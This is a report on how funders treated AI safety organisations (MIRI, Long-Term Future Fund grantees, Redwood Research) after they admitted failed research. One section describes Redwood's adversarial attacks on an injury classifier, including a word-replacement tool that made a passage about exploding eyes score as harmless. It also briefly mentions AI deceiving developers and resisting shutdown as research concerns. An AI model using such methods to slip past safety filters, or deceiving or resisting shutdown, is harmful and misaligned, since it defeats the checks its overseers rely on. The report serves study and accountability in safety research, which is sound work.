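MIRI received two large donations within five months of its admission. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that an anonymous longtime supporter donated cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for $15.6 million. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of this per year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. The day before the announcement, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million, almost exactly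 what Open Philanthropy was paying MIRI per year.

The two gifts totaled about $20 million, compared with the $14.6 million in general support that Open Philanthropy gave from 2016 to 2021. Judged only by their dates and amounts, the gifts would be the best evidence in MIRI's history that donors reward candor.

The two donors were probably not rewarding MIRI for admitting failure. MIRI's announcement of the donations did not mention the failed research or give either donor's reasons. Both donors had also supported MIRI in 2017, before it had any failure to admit. The anonymous donor gave $1.01 million that year, and Buterin had given more than $1 million in total before 2021.

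Buterin was also giving to many causes at once. According to *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, the creators of several joke cryptocurrencies had sent him huge quantities of them as a publicity stunt, assuming he would never sell them. In mid-May he started selling them and giving away the proceeds. GiveWell received nearly 13 times as much of Ethereum's currency as MIRI, and the Charter Cities Institute about half as much as MIRI.

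Cryptocurrency prices probably mattered more to MIRI's funding than anything it had written. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) notes that donors with cryptocurrency wealth had historically given it substantial support in boom years. The donations show at most that admitting failure did not put off two wealthy people who already trusted MIRI. The yearly limit on the larger gift suggests that its donor wanted to keep MIRI going for a long time, whatever it chose to work on. Such support was useful to MIRI, which had just dropped its main plan and had not found another.

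### From research to public argument

MIRI's annual spending from 2019 to 2023 ranged from a high of $7.7 million in 2020 to a low of $5.4 million in 2022. In a late 2024 status update, MIRI wrote that it had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and had begun turning to communications and governance research in 2023. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone far too slowly to prevent a disaster. They now wanted governments to agree to suspend frontier AI research.

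This went further than the 2020 statement, in which Soares had given up on one project and was looking for a better one. It was also easier to tell donors, because it came with a new plan and attributed MIRI's failure to a difficulty everyone in the field shared.

MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It had planned a fundraiser for that winter, its first since 2019, but called it off because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well. It did not know how many of the people who had funded its research would also fund the new work.

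### The 2025 fundraiser and the 2026 gifts

MIRI (2025) expected its reserves to fall to $10 million by the end of 2025 and asked donors for $6 million to bring them back to two years' spending. It had a communications team of about seven people. The team's main recent work was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger of AI far more capable than people. Another team worked on how governments could halt the development of such AI. Only a small amount of technical alignment research remained.

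The appeal presented all this as a pivot and did not say that the earlier research had failed. The failure came up only in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets, and later asked which of its failures had been justifiable given what it knew at the time. A MIRI employee, who was not speaking for the organization, named the "research push of 2020/2021", called it "absolutely the right bet", and wrote that it had resulted in essentially nothing. The dates don't exactly match those of the 2017 project. The employee may have meant its final phase, when MIRI's staff was at its largest, or whatever the researchers tried next.

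The commenter also asked how MIRI had divided its budget among projects and how past work could help predict the value of future work. The employee couldn't offer much on either point. MIRI meant to keep trying things it had never tried before, and the employee thought donors who wanted to know in advance what their money would produce should give it less. In the employee's view, the right donors for MIRI were those who expected many of its projects to fail and a few to succeed spectacularly.

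On this view, MIRI can admit failures without losing much support because its supporters have already taken them into account. The exchange was in one respect a harder test than the 2020 statement, since MIRI was now asking for money. But most donors probably didn't see the exchange, because it was far down in the comments.

About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, nearly a third of it on December 31. This released the SFF's $1.6 million, the largest matching pledge in that year's round. The $3.4 million total was 57% of the target but the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser. MIRI counted 155 returning donors, who gave 62% of the $1.8 million, and 195 new ones, who gave the rest. So a good number of earlier supporters stayed with MIRI through a failed project and a change of strategy. We can't tell from these figures how many others had stopped giving, or why.

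Two larger gifts followed in early 2026. In January, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million; the stated purpose was to complete the fundraiser's goal. Shortly afterward, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, and MIRI reported no reason for his gift. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

Anyone who gave in those months was funding communications and policy work, which MIRI had described at length, and MIRI was still publishing mainly policy proposals and public arguments in the fall of 2026. Donors therefore seem to have been supporting the new strategy rather than rewarding MIRI for its honesty about the old one. That honesty may have helped indirectly, because MIRI would have had less reason to adopt a new strategy for donors to support if it had kept insisting that its research was promising.

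### Why Open Philanthropy did not return

Open Philanthropy appears to have made no grant for MIRI's own work after February 2020. When MIRI explained in 2024 and 2025 why it had not needed to raise money, it credited the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and mentioned no later grant. The 2020 grant covered two years, so a renewal would have been due around the start of 2022. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it didn't renew the grant.

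It may have decided that the research wasn't worth funding, as it had suspected since 2016. MIRI had now reported that its main project had largely failed, and MIRI had no new project to assess. If staff turned MIRI down for this reason, they were acting on the failure and not on MIRI's honesty about it, but the result for MIRI would have been the same. A grantee that had kept quiet about an equally bad failure might have won another grant, especially if its research was secret.

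This explanation doesn't account for the earlier grants, which Open Philanthropy made despite its doubts. By 2022, MIRI's own assessment had changed, but so had Open Philanthropy's procedure for making grants. Open Philanthropy ended the committee behind the last two grants just as the 2020 grant was running out, so MIRI could no longer count on a few enthusiasts to outweigh a skeptic. MIRI might have lost its funding then even if it had never admitted failure.

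MIRI may also not have asked for money. It had received $20 million from other donors in 2021 and was doing less research. In 2022 it spent $5.4 million, of which the anonymous gift alone could cover $2.5 million. A program officer looking for places where money would make a difference had little reason to start with MIRI. This explanation is enough to account for 2022 to 2024, and it has the most direct support of any, because MIRI itself wrote that it hadn't needed to raise money for some time.

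This explanation fits 2025 less well, when MIRI publicly asked for $6 million and fell well short. It also conflicts with Habryka's claim that MIRI could not get money from Open Philanthropy, which implies that MIRI would have accepted some.

By then MIRI and Open Philanthropy disagreed about what would help. MIRI's leaders had written in December 2020 that they were pessimistic about most alignment proposals they had seen, and that their next projects would probably not resemble what was popular elsewhere. By 2024 they thought the whole field was moving too slowly. Open Philanthropy was preparing its large 2025 call for technical safety research. It could have preferred other grantees because of this disagreement, without thinking less of MIRI for admitting failure.

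Reputation may have played a part too. MIRI has close ties to the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on rationality. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz objected to what rationalists tolerated under their "decoupling norms", the habit of judging an idea apart from its context and associations. He wrote that he couldn't choose the norms of the effective altruism community but could control whether he fueled them. He added that many people at Open Philanthropy disagreed with him. Staff might therefore have wanted to fund a group that he did not want to pay for.

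Moskovitz's later gifts count against this explanation, at least for recent years. Besides the $10 million for MIRI, he gave $3 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. The Lightcone gift was his largest contribution in the SFF's 2026 round. He may have changed his mind about these groups, or his objections may never have extended to them. MIRI thanked him personally and did not mention Coefficient Giving, so his gift to MIRI doesn't show what Coefficient Giving's staff think of MIRI now or what they thought in early 2022, when the last grant ended.

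## Small grants that did not work out: the Long-Term Future Fund's record since 2018

Researchers on LTFF grants had much less financial security than MIRI. A grant often paid one person for a few months or a year, and anyone who wanted to continue had to apply again. The fund's managers expected many of these projects to fail. For a few years they also explained publicly, before the work started, why a particular grant might fail, and they sometimes reviewed the results when the grantee applied again.

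### Doubts published in advance

The LTFF's first two rounds went mostly to established organizations, with little explanation. From November 2018 a new team that included Oliver Habryka made more speculative grants, many to individuals, and wrote about them at length. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended grants worth $923,150. The manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote the explanation for it. Habryka thought funders gave too little feedback, so he tried to give his actual reasons and biggest hesitations.

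One grant went to Alexander Turner, a PhD student working on "impact measures", mathematical rules meant to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Habryka thought the work was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on what he considered the core problems. He recommended the grant because he admired how Turner worked and because researchers he trusted were more hopeful about the idea. He asked readers not to treat the grant as an endorsement of the research direction. Because Habryka already expected little progress, he would have had little reason to think less of Turner if impact measures had failed.

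Habryka expected Metaculus, a forecasting platform, to struggle unless someone worked on it full-time. Nobody did, so he recommended less than the $150,000 it had requested. Another grantee had left a job and wanted time to try new projects. Habryka wrote that he would probably not recommend another six months of funding unless the grantee found a "relatively exciting" new direction.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), Habryka warned readers not to add up such criticisms. He had many criticisms of almost every project he funded, and he often chose a project because nobody else had applied to do anything like it. For example, he backed an AI safety "unconference" in Montreal because he thought it would be valuable even if the organizer ran it only moderately well. He also guessed that the August grants were about 25% less cost-effective than the April ones. A grantee could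 therefore fall well short of the ideal and still do about as well as Habryka had expected.

### From long writeups to a database

The explanations were already shorter that November, when Habryka wrote a paragraph or two on each of 15 grants worth $471,000 in total. The team had run out of time, and he planned to add more detail within a few weeks. Long explanations returned in 2020, and in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) a single renewal could take up a page or more.

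By November 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund had heard that its reports might be discouraging people from applying. In that month's report, it encouraged applicants who disliked publicity to apply anyway (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). It already showed grantees the text before publishing it, and it could refer applicants to private donors who published nothing. It also announced its first anonymous grant, of up to $40,000 to a PhD student, and asked Rohin Shah, an outside researcher, to check the decision.

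On November 13, 2021, Asya Bergal and Jonas Vollmer announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* that any applicant could now decline a public report. EA Funds said that declining would very rarely affect an individual's chances of funding, but might slightly lower an established organization's. Several people had told the fund that they weren't applying because of the reports. Some feared that a report would hurt their job prospects, and others wanted money for mental health support and didn't want this widely known. Some donors objected that they could no longer tell what their money paid for, and one suggested publishing totals for each type of grant without names.

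The number of grants rose from 34 in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023, while most managers worked on the fund for only three to ten hours a week. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023), who had chaired it since 2021, wrote that she had stopped requiring detailed reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. A public database replaced the reports, listing each grantee's name, the amount and a short project summary. Bergal had hoped that managers would still explain grants voluntarily, but later thought it obvious that they wouldn't without active encouragement. She considered the change a good trade because it let the fund make more and better grants.

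Few grantees used the new privacy option at first. Bergal counted two in the December 2021 report. For January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 52, whose grants totaled $1.41 million. The fund paid out 327 grants in that period, so roughly one in six was missing from the public record. Nobody outside the fund can tell whether the missing projects failed more often than the others.

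Losing the long writeups matters more here than the missing names. When a grantee applied again, the fund manager had often explained in the writeup what the previous grant had produced and how much that counted in the new decision. A database entry records the second grant but not what the manager thought of the first.

### Sempere's review of the early grants

The fund did not publish a systematic account of how its grants had turned out. Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, attempted one in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), at the suggestion of Ozzie Gooen, who built forecasting software. Sempere covered the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 by how well they had gone.

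| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He judged each grant by whether it had achieved what the fund intended, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. A modest project that went to plan could therefore rank above an ambitious one that fell short but did more good.

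Sempere relied mainly on brief searches of Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He did not contact grantees systematically, because that would have taken much more time and he wanted to see how much an outsider could find out without doing so. The six grants in the last category show the limits of this method. They averaged $48,000, compared with about $30,000 for the 11 successful ones, so he knew least about some of the largest grants. He first assumed these projects had failed, but after following up on some of them, he learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to judge.

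Depending on what happened to those six, between 48% and 74% of the grants did at least as well as expected. Sempere wrote of a success rate of 30% to 40%. That is lower than his table implies by number of grants, and closer to the share by money, about 41%. He found the rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. People who had done similar work before their grant seemed to do significantly better.

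Sempere published individual assessments of only two grants, and neither was a failure. Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, had raised his average views from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere judged that this grant had gone better than expected. Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community center in Moscow. When Sempere asked him about it, he said the grant had kept the center going until it could support itself. Sempere judged that the grant had gone as well as expected.

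Sempere kept the other assessments private because people might find them unfair or stressful. A public negative review could make a researcher who had produced nothing feel worse, or lead others to treat them badly. He thought most of these people had taken reasonable risks, and he knew his judgments were speculative. He showed the full version, including which grantees he considered unsuccessful, to some of the fund's managers, who decided on renewals. Some of them found it at least somewhat useful. The public, and perhaps the grantees, could not read it.

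Sempere and Gooen had financial ties to the LTFF. It had given Sempere $41,337 in November 2020 for a year of independent research, part of it with Gooen, and Gooen had received grants in both of the rounds under review. The review was still unflattering, and no one else had done one.

Readers interpreted the results differently. One thought they looked so good that the fund must be taking too little risk. Another set aside the six unknown cases and noticed that pleasant and unpleasant surprises were about equally common, which suggested the managers' expectations had been realistic. A third thought a success rate meant little without comparable figures for other funders. Gooen, who had read the private version, found few surprises in it. A 2019 grantee gave Sempere permission to publish the assessment of their grant.

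Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, welcomed the review and wanted more like it. He suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that enough forum users upvoted, whatever it concluded. He had been more guarded the previous December, when he wrote that some of the April 2019 grants "weren't good" but wouldn't name them because public criticism might hurt the recipients.

Sempere's review contains almost no information about how candid grantees were about failure. He judged six grants disappointing himself, and didn't report whether the grantees agreed or had told the fund. Because the grantees aren't named, outsiders can't check whether they applied again.

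### Grantees who came back

We can follow a few people through the fund's own reports whose first grants produced unfinished or off-topic work. None of them seems to have publicly called the work a failure, so these cases show how fund managers treated weak results, whether or not the grantee was open about them.

Tegan McCaslin received a grant in April 2019 for independent research on forecasting AI. Habryka, who had read only a little of her work, wrote that if she sought funding for more solo research in six months, he would want to spend much more time reviewing her output first. She received a second grant, of $40,000, that November. Habryka based it on testimonials, her work with researchers he trusted, and her unpublished drafts.

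In 2021 the fund gave her a third grant, of $80,401, and this time Daniel Eth, a guest manager, described the results in detail. Her main outputs from the first two grants, over two years, were a report comparing the brains of birds and primates and a draft comparing biological evolution with deep learning. Eth thought the questions were important and neglected and the method was mostly sound, but both projects had too few data points to support strong conclusions. He was also unsure whether working alone suited her best, and he suggested that she share more unfinished work to get feedback. The report and draft were enough for a larger grant because Eth had read them and wanted more work of the same kind.

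Another renewal, of $41,869 to an anonymous PhD student, came with much sharper criticism. Adam Gleave, a fund manager and AI researcher, admired the student's publications, but none of the work so far had focused directly on improving the long-term future, the fund's purpose. Gleave funded the student for their skills and expected them to change topics. He put the chance that this would not happen within three years at about 25%, in which case he would regret the grant.

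Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg was writing fiction meant to convey ideas about catastrophic risks. She received $20,000 in August 2019 and another $20,000 in November, based on drafts. Habryka said she should probably seek funding elsewhere after that. He hoped the book would be far enough along by then for outsiders to judge and perhaps fund it. The fund told the note-taking company Roam Research something similar after two grants, and the company soon raised money from investors. In both cases the fund said its support would probably end, but not in response to failure.

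Habryka had doubted Turner's research direction, but the fund gave Turner $30,000 in 2020 to study a different question, when and why AI systems would seek power. In 2021 it gave him another $30,000 to formalize the problem of avoiding side effects, which is close to his original topic. Habryka's low expectations for that topic evidently did not count against him.

The reports are much simpler where the first grant had clearly gone well. In September 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) gave Miles $60,000, up from $39,000. It also gave $25,000 to Joe Collman, who had used an earlier $10,000 to study "debate", a proposed method for making AI systems safe by having them argue against each other. Gleave cited positive feedback on Collman's work and a new collaboration with a researcher at OpenAI.

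The clearest failure in the public record is a $100,000 grant the fund made in July 2022 to Lone Pine Games, to develop and market a video game about why an AI system might resist being switched off. It came to light almost two years later, when a third party browsing the grants database found little to show for the money and wrote a critical post. In *Review of past grants* (2024), the primary evaluator, evidently Habryka, agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it today. But he thought most early-stage ventures end this way, and that $100,000 paid for only two to five months of a competent software engineer's time. He had made the grant when money was unusually plentiful, and the developer might still publish something.

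Habryka attributed the failure more to the low odds of success and the conditions at the time than to the developer. He didn't say in his response whether Lone Pine had told the fund that the project was going badly or had ever asked for more money.

There is no comparable public case of the fund refusing a named person after a failed grant. Such refusals could still be common, because the fund doesn't publish rejections.

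### What managers said about earlier failures

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) gave their clearest account of renewals in a public question-and-answer session in December 2020. Gleave wrote that the fund was happy to renew grants to people who were making strong progress, if working independently was still their best option. The bar was higher than for a first grant. The fund would support a project that would probably fail, but it would not pay again for one that was "clearly not working". Most grants paid for career changes or one-off projects, so he didn't expect most to be renewed.

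On this policy, a researcher who admits that a project has failed should expect to lose funding for it. The policy leaves open whether the same person could get funding for a new project. Habryka had taken a generous view of this in 2019 when discussing the EA Hotel, which housed people working on altruistic projects almost for free. He thought people who took risks on such projects in a reasonable way should at least get their expenses back if the idea didn't work out. He also worried that a demanding admissions process would make the hotel less useful as a safety net, and could accept such a process only if people trusted it to recognize good applicants even after their latest project had failed dramatically.

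Evan Hubinger, a guest manager at the fund in 2021, wanted to give researchers with a strong record "a sort of tenure". He would support their next idea even if he didn't find it compelling, so that they would feel free to follow their own judgment. He applied this to John Wentworth, who received $35,000 to test whether AI systems and people naturally form similar concepts. Hubinger liked that project, but wrote that he would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't.

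A researcher with this sort of tenure risks little by reporting that one idea failed, whereas a newcomer whose only grant has produced nothing has no earlier successes to point to. The fund's tolerance for risk helps newcomers most on their first application, when managers are judging their promise, because by the second application there is a result to look at.

Some refusals would have been unrelated to results. Gleave thought it was hard to do great work independently and wanted a good case that no organization would suit the applicant. Other managers worried more about the incentives in academia and were more willing to support people who worked alone, so an application's outcome could depend on who read it.

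In 2020 the fund required all grantees to submit a progress report on how they had spent the money, and managers evaluated past work in detail when someone applied for a renewal. By 2024 the reports were due every six months, and an EA Funds manager called them useful for evaluating future grants to the same recipient. The manager didn't say whether a frank account of failure made a better impression than a vague one.

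A vague report was of limited use to a grantee who planned to apply again, because the fund's managers would look at the work anyway. Admitting failure would have told them little they wouldn't soon learn, and it might have shown good judgment. A grantee who didn't plan to reapply could be vague at little risk, because the fund considered most of its grants too small to evaluate in detail afterward.

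Grantees who failed did not usually have to repay the money. The grant agreements often allowed the fund to reclaim it if progress was unsatisfactory, but the EA Funds manager was nervous about doing so unless both sides had agreed in advance what satisfactory progress meant. The manager was much more comfortable reclaiming money that someone had spent on something else, and believed that the makers of the video game had put in the hours they promised. Some grantees themselves asked to use the money differently or to return it when they thought they had underperformed, but hardly anyone outside the fund hears of these admissions of failure.

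### What the fund's private files could show

Between March 2022 and March 2023, the LTFF received 878 applications and funded 263. The other 600 or so may include applications from people who had reported a failed project and wanted another chance, or from people who had hidden a failure.

In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, an LTFF manager explained that the fund kept rejections private because its choices were highly subjective and other funders might copy a published rejection instead of judging the project themselves. Publishing negative information would also make applying riskier and might discourage promising people. This secrecy makes the fund's treatment of failure hard to study, but it also gives rejected researchers a better chance elsewhere. The manager noted that other funders often didn't ask whether the LTFF had already turned a project down.

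Applicants often didn't know why they were rejected either. One manager recalled writing fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant and then being talked out of sending it. So even a researcher willing to speak publicly about a rejection may not know whether an earlier failure contributed to it.

The Long-Term Future Fund has published fictionalized examples of applications near its funding bar. One set includes a request for $60,000 to continue independent safety research for six months. These examples give donors an idea of what more money would buy, but readers can't use them to trace a real person's earlier results. Another set describes projects that the fund very narrowly rejected because it lacked the money.

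Money also became scarcer when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX and the people behind it had been a major source of funding for this kind of work, and after the collapse the LTFF received more applications while less money was available. A person with one weak result might have won a renewal in mid-2022 and been turned down with the same application a year later.

The progress reports and applications in EA Funds' files might make it possible to compare returning grantees who plainly reported failure with those who kept quiet about it, which the public record doesn't allow. The comparison would still leave out people who never applied again because they expected a refusal.

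## Redwood Research's admissions since 2022 and the grants before and after them

Redwood Research, a nonprofit, began working on alignment in 2021. By early 2023 its leaders were disappointed with both of its original lines of research and had described one of the disappointments publicly and in detail. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood another $5.3 million that June, whereas MIRI apparently received nothing more from Open Philanthropy after its own admission.

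### The injury classifier

Redwood's first project was practice for a problem that may arise with much more capable AI systems. Such a system might behave well in almost every situation but do something disastrous in a rare one that ordinary testing would probably miss. One proposed remedy is adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the system fail and the developers then train it on those inputs.

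*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood tried adversarial training on a program that continues stories, with physical injuries standing in for disasters. A language model tuned on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, then estimated the probability that someone was injured in the new sentence. If the estimate was above a set threshold, the program discarded the sentence and generated another. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but contractors could recognize a failure without special training.

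The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labeled examples and then attacked it in three ways:

- Contractors wrote almost 1,500 passages meant to describe an injury that the classifier would overlook.
- GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, paraphrased these passages into about 12,500 more.
- Contractors rewrote existing passages with a tool that listed replacements for any word they clicked, ranked by how much each would lower the classifier's estimate.

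The team retrained the classifier on the results as it went along.

Without the classifier, about 2.4% of the new sentences contained an injury. With the classifier and a very cautious threshold, the rate fell to about 0.003%. The program threw away a third of the proposed sentences at that threshold, but human raters noticed almost no loss of quality.

The 0.003% failure rate was measured before any adversarial training. Afterward the rate was 0.002%, but the difference means little because the earlier figure rested on two failures in a test set of about 100,000 examples. The low failure rate came almost entirely from the ordinary classifier and the cautious threshold. The main measurable benefit of adversarial training was that contractors using the rewriting tool needed 26 minutes to find a failure instead of 13.

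### The September 2022 correction

When Redwood announced these results, it presented them as progress toward techniques that might make an AI system much less likely to deceive its developers. In the comments, Oliver Habryka of the LTFF asked whether the project had worked. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude but saw a doubling. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's lead author, replied that he had hoped for more too, but thought the team had made some real progress.

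In September 2022 the team took back much of the announcement in a second post. They had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and wrote that they "fell well short of that target." They regretted giving a misleading impression and added a notice to the original announcement. They still considered the project a useful learning experience.

The post also reported new experiments, most of them unflattering:

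- A team member spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.1%.
- The classifier had barely learned from the adversarial examples. With the threshold at 50%, it judged more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites to be harmless, although contractors had labeled most such rewrites injurious.
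- The rewriting tool made contractors about twice as fast at finding weak failures. An earlier, informal experiment had suggested a factor of ten. The team guessed that the tool helped more with blatant failures like the exploding eyes.

The team added that it had not demonstrated a negative result, because its own choices might explain the failure. It had told contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier saw few blatant ones in training. It had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final version of the tool, so contractors could keep using the same few tricks. The task was also a poor stand-in for the real danger. The classifier could miss an injury because it didn't understand the sentence, whereas the team was worried about AI systems that understand what they are doing.

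To a funder, this admission meant that the project had failed but the idea might still work. The team concluded only that robustness is hard to achieve for people who make a lot of mistakes along the way. It was still excited about adversarial training and planned to study it on simpler tasks that a computer could check. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, later recalled that this follow-up work ran for several months, made less progress than the team wanted, and then stopped. Redwood had been frank about the failure of one project while it still had hope for the approach, but it gave up the approach itself with much less publicity.

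The post was much more useful to other researchers than MIRI's 2020 statement, because they could see what the team had tried and what it would change. One reader praised Redwood for not always presenting its research positively, and thought it had avoided similar overstatements since.

The team thanked Habryka and Holden Karnofsky, among others, for detailed feedback on the post. Karnofsky was then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's largest funder, and sat on Redwood's board. He therefore knew about the failure before the public did and helped Redwood word the admission.

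### Disappointment with interpretability

Redwood's other early focus was interpretability. Researchers in this field often propose an explanation of how a model does something internally and support it with a few experiments. Redwood developed a stricter test of these explanations, called causal scrubbing.

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model by swapping the model's internal activity between inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, then measuring how much of the model's performance survives. For example, if one part of a model only detects whether a sentence is about the past, replacing its activity on one sentence about the past with its activity on another should hardly change the model's predictions. If the explanation leaves out something important, the replacements will destroy it and performance will drop.

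In late 2022 the team applied the method to a variety of explanations that researchers had proposed over the years. In a podcast Redwood Research published in January 2026, co-founder Buck Shlegeris recalled that the team had believed it had good explanations of some of what these models were doing, and that the unimpressive scores "kind of shook us a little."

His colleague Ryan Greenblatt had meanwhile been studying how very small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked this question because the choice matters a lot to the model's performance, whereas he thought many researchers picked behavior that looked easy to explain. He found many small rules, with layers of corrections to them, and saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's behavior except by training another model. Greenblatt concluded that a published explanation may describe a real mechanism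 but miss many smaller ones that together matter more. Redwood never published most of this work.

Shlegeris recalls that his doubts came to a head in December 2022, during a week-long break in an interpretability bootcamp that Redwood was running for a few dozen junior people. He wondered whether the research was worth so much of Redwood's effort. He and Greenblatt had also been listing problems that interpretability might solve, and they kept finding easier ways to solve most of them.

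In the podcast, Shlegeris said Redwood should basically not have done interpretability. He wishes the team had thought harder about how AI was likely to develop and what a safety plan would require, which he believes would have led it to different work sooner. Greenblatt had just called the same conclusion pretty reasonable, though he had no strong view on what Redwood should have done instead. Neither dismisses the field, and Shlegeris thinks interpretability research may be worthwhile for reasons other than the ones that attracted Redwood. He likes to keep track of such changes in goals.

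This is a clear admission of failure, but it came three years after the disappointment. In the spring of 2023 Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, still called causal scrubbing its most significant output. His remark is consistent with what Shlegeris said later, since a good test can show that most explanations are poor. But someone who read only Thomas's remark would not have learned how discouraged the team was.

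### Who lost their jobs

Redwood had about six staff in mid-2021 and planned to double its technical staff every six months. A year later it had roughly 20 people, counting interns and part-timers. It shrank to four full-time employees in late 2023 and later to only Shlegeris and Greenblatt. By then it had moved on to other safety research. It had grown back to 12 full-time employees by the time of the podcast.

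According to Shlegeris, everyone who had worked on adversarial training left, mainly because the project wasn't going very well. Some of the interpretability researchers left too, partly by their own choice and partly by his. Later, the leaders considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies, and told staff who asked about job security that they had none.

Redwood's continued funding did not protect the jobs of most of the people who had done the research. Its leaders could admit that a project had failed and use general support for the next one, but an employee hired for the failed project might have to find another job.

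### The grants on one timeline

Open Philanthropy has said almost nothing about why it funded Redwood. For the 2021 grants, it named Nick Beckstead as the investigator and described Redwood's purpose in one sentence. It explained the two later general support grants just as briefly and did not give a duration for the last one, which Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research* (2026) dates to June 2023.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Per year | Timing and purpose |
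|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy (four grants) | $9.42 million | Unknown | General support, before the paper |
| First half of 2022 | SFF | $1.274 million | Unknown | General support, before the correction |
| August 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $10.7 million | $7.1 million | General support, a month before the correction |
| First half of 2023 | SFF | $1.098 million | Unknown | General support, after the correction |
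| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $5.3 million | Unknown | General support, after the correction |
| After the 2025 call for proposals | Open Philanthropy | $1.1 million | Unknown | Collaborations with outside researchers |

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood a total of $25.4 million in general support, but not all of it paid for research. Redwood also ran Constellation, a shared office for people working on AI safety, including many of Open Philanthropy's staff. Thomas wrote in 2023 that about a third of the money Redwood had received from Open Philanthropy by then was for Constellation. If that share holds for the 18-month grant made in August 2022, Redwood had about $4.8 million a year for its own work and $2.4 million a year for the office.

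The June 2023 grant is the hardest to interpret. The 2022 grant was due to last until about February 2024. If the new grant was for the following year, Open Philanthropy's total support fell by about a quarter, from $7.1 million a year to $5.3 million. If it had to last 18 months, total annual support fell by half. But if it was for one year and none of it was for Constellation, support for Redwood's own work rose slightly. Redwood was also losing staff, so even a much smaller grant might have been generous for each remaining researcher.

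Redwood had also lost a large grant for an unrelated reason. FTX's philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, had promised it $6.6 million, but FTX collapsed before paying. The June 2023 grant may have partly replaced that money. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees affected by the collapse, but it is unclear whether Redwood applied.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's two grants to Redwood are easier to compare. In the first half of 2022, the fund recommended $1,274,000 of Jaan Tallinn's money. A year later, its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) listed $1,098,000, 14% less. The correction had been public for months by then, so recommenders who looked into Redwood could easily have found it.

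The drop was larger relative to the SFF's budget. The SFF more than doubled its total grants between 2022 and 2023, so Redwood's share fell from about 7% to under 3%. The SFF may not have thought less of Redwood, which had recently received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy and so needed the SFF's money less. We can conclude only that Redwood still got another large grant after publicly admitting failure.

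The $1.1 million grant listed by Good Ventures was for work with outside researchers under Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals. It is evidence that Open Philanthropy still trusted Redwood to run projects, but not that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund its earlier ones.

### The 2023 critique and the replies

At the end of March 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum, after showing Redwood a draft. They acknowledged some useful research but found the output underwhelming for about $21 million in funding, two-thirds of it for Redwood itself. They thought a better-run Redwood could have done the same work for $4 million to $8 million over two years. They also believed funders should start young organizations on smaller grants and let them build a track record.

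Redwood's honesty made it easier to criticize, because the critics could quote its own words from September about the failure of the injury classifier. They called the failure "wholly unsurprising," since hundreds or thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make models robust to such attacks, with little success. They thought more senior machine learning researchers and a more thorough literature search could have saved a lot of time and money. But they credited Redwood for being willing to abandon an approach that wasn't working, which they thought many organizations and academic labs fail to do.

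One of the critics' comparisons was too harsh. They wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which received about $3 million a year, but had not produced 3.5 times as much. That ratio appears to include the money for Constellation. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant gave Redwood's own work only about 1.6 times the center's annual funding. The critics also noted that the comparison looked better for Redwood when based on the number of researchers.

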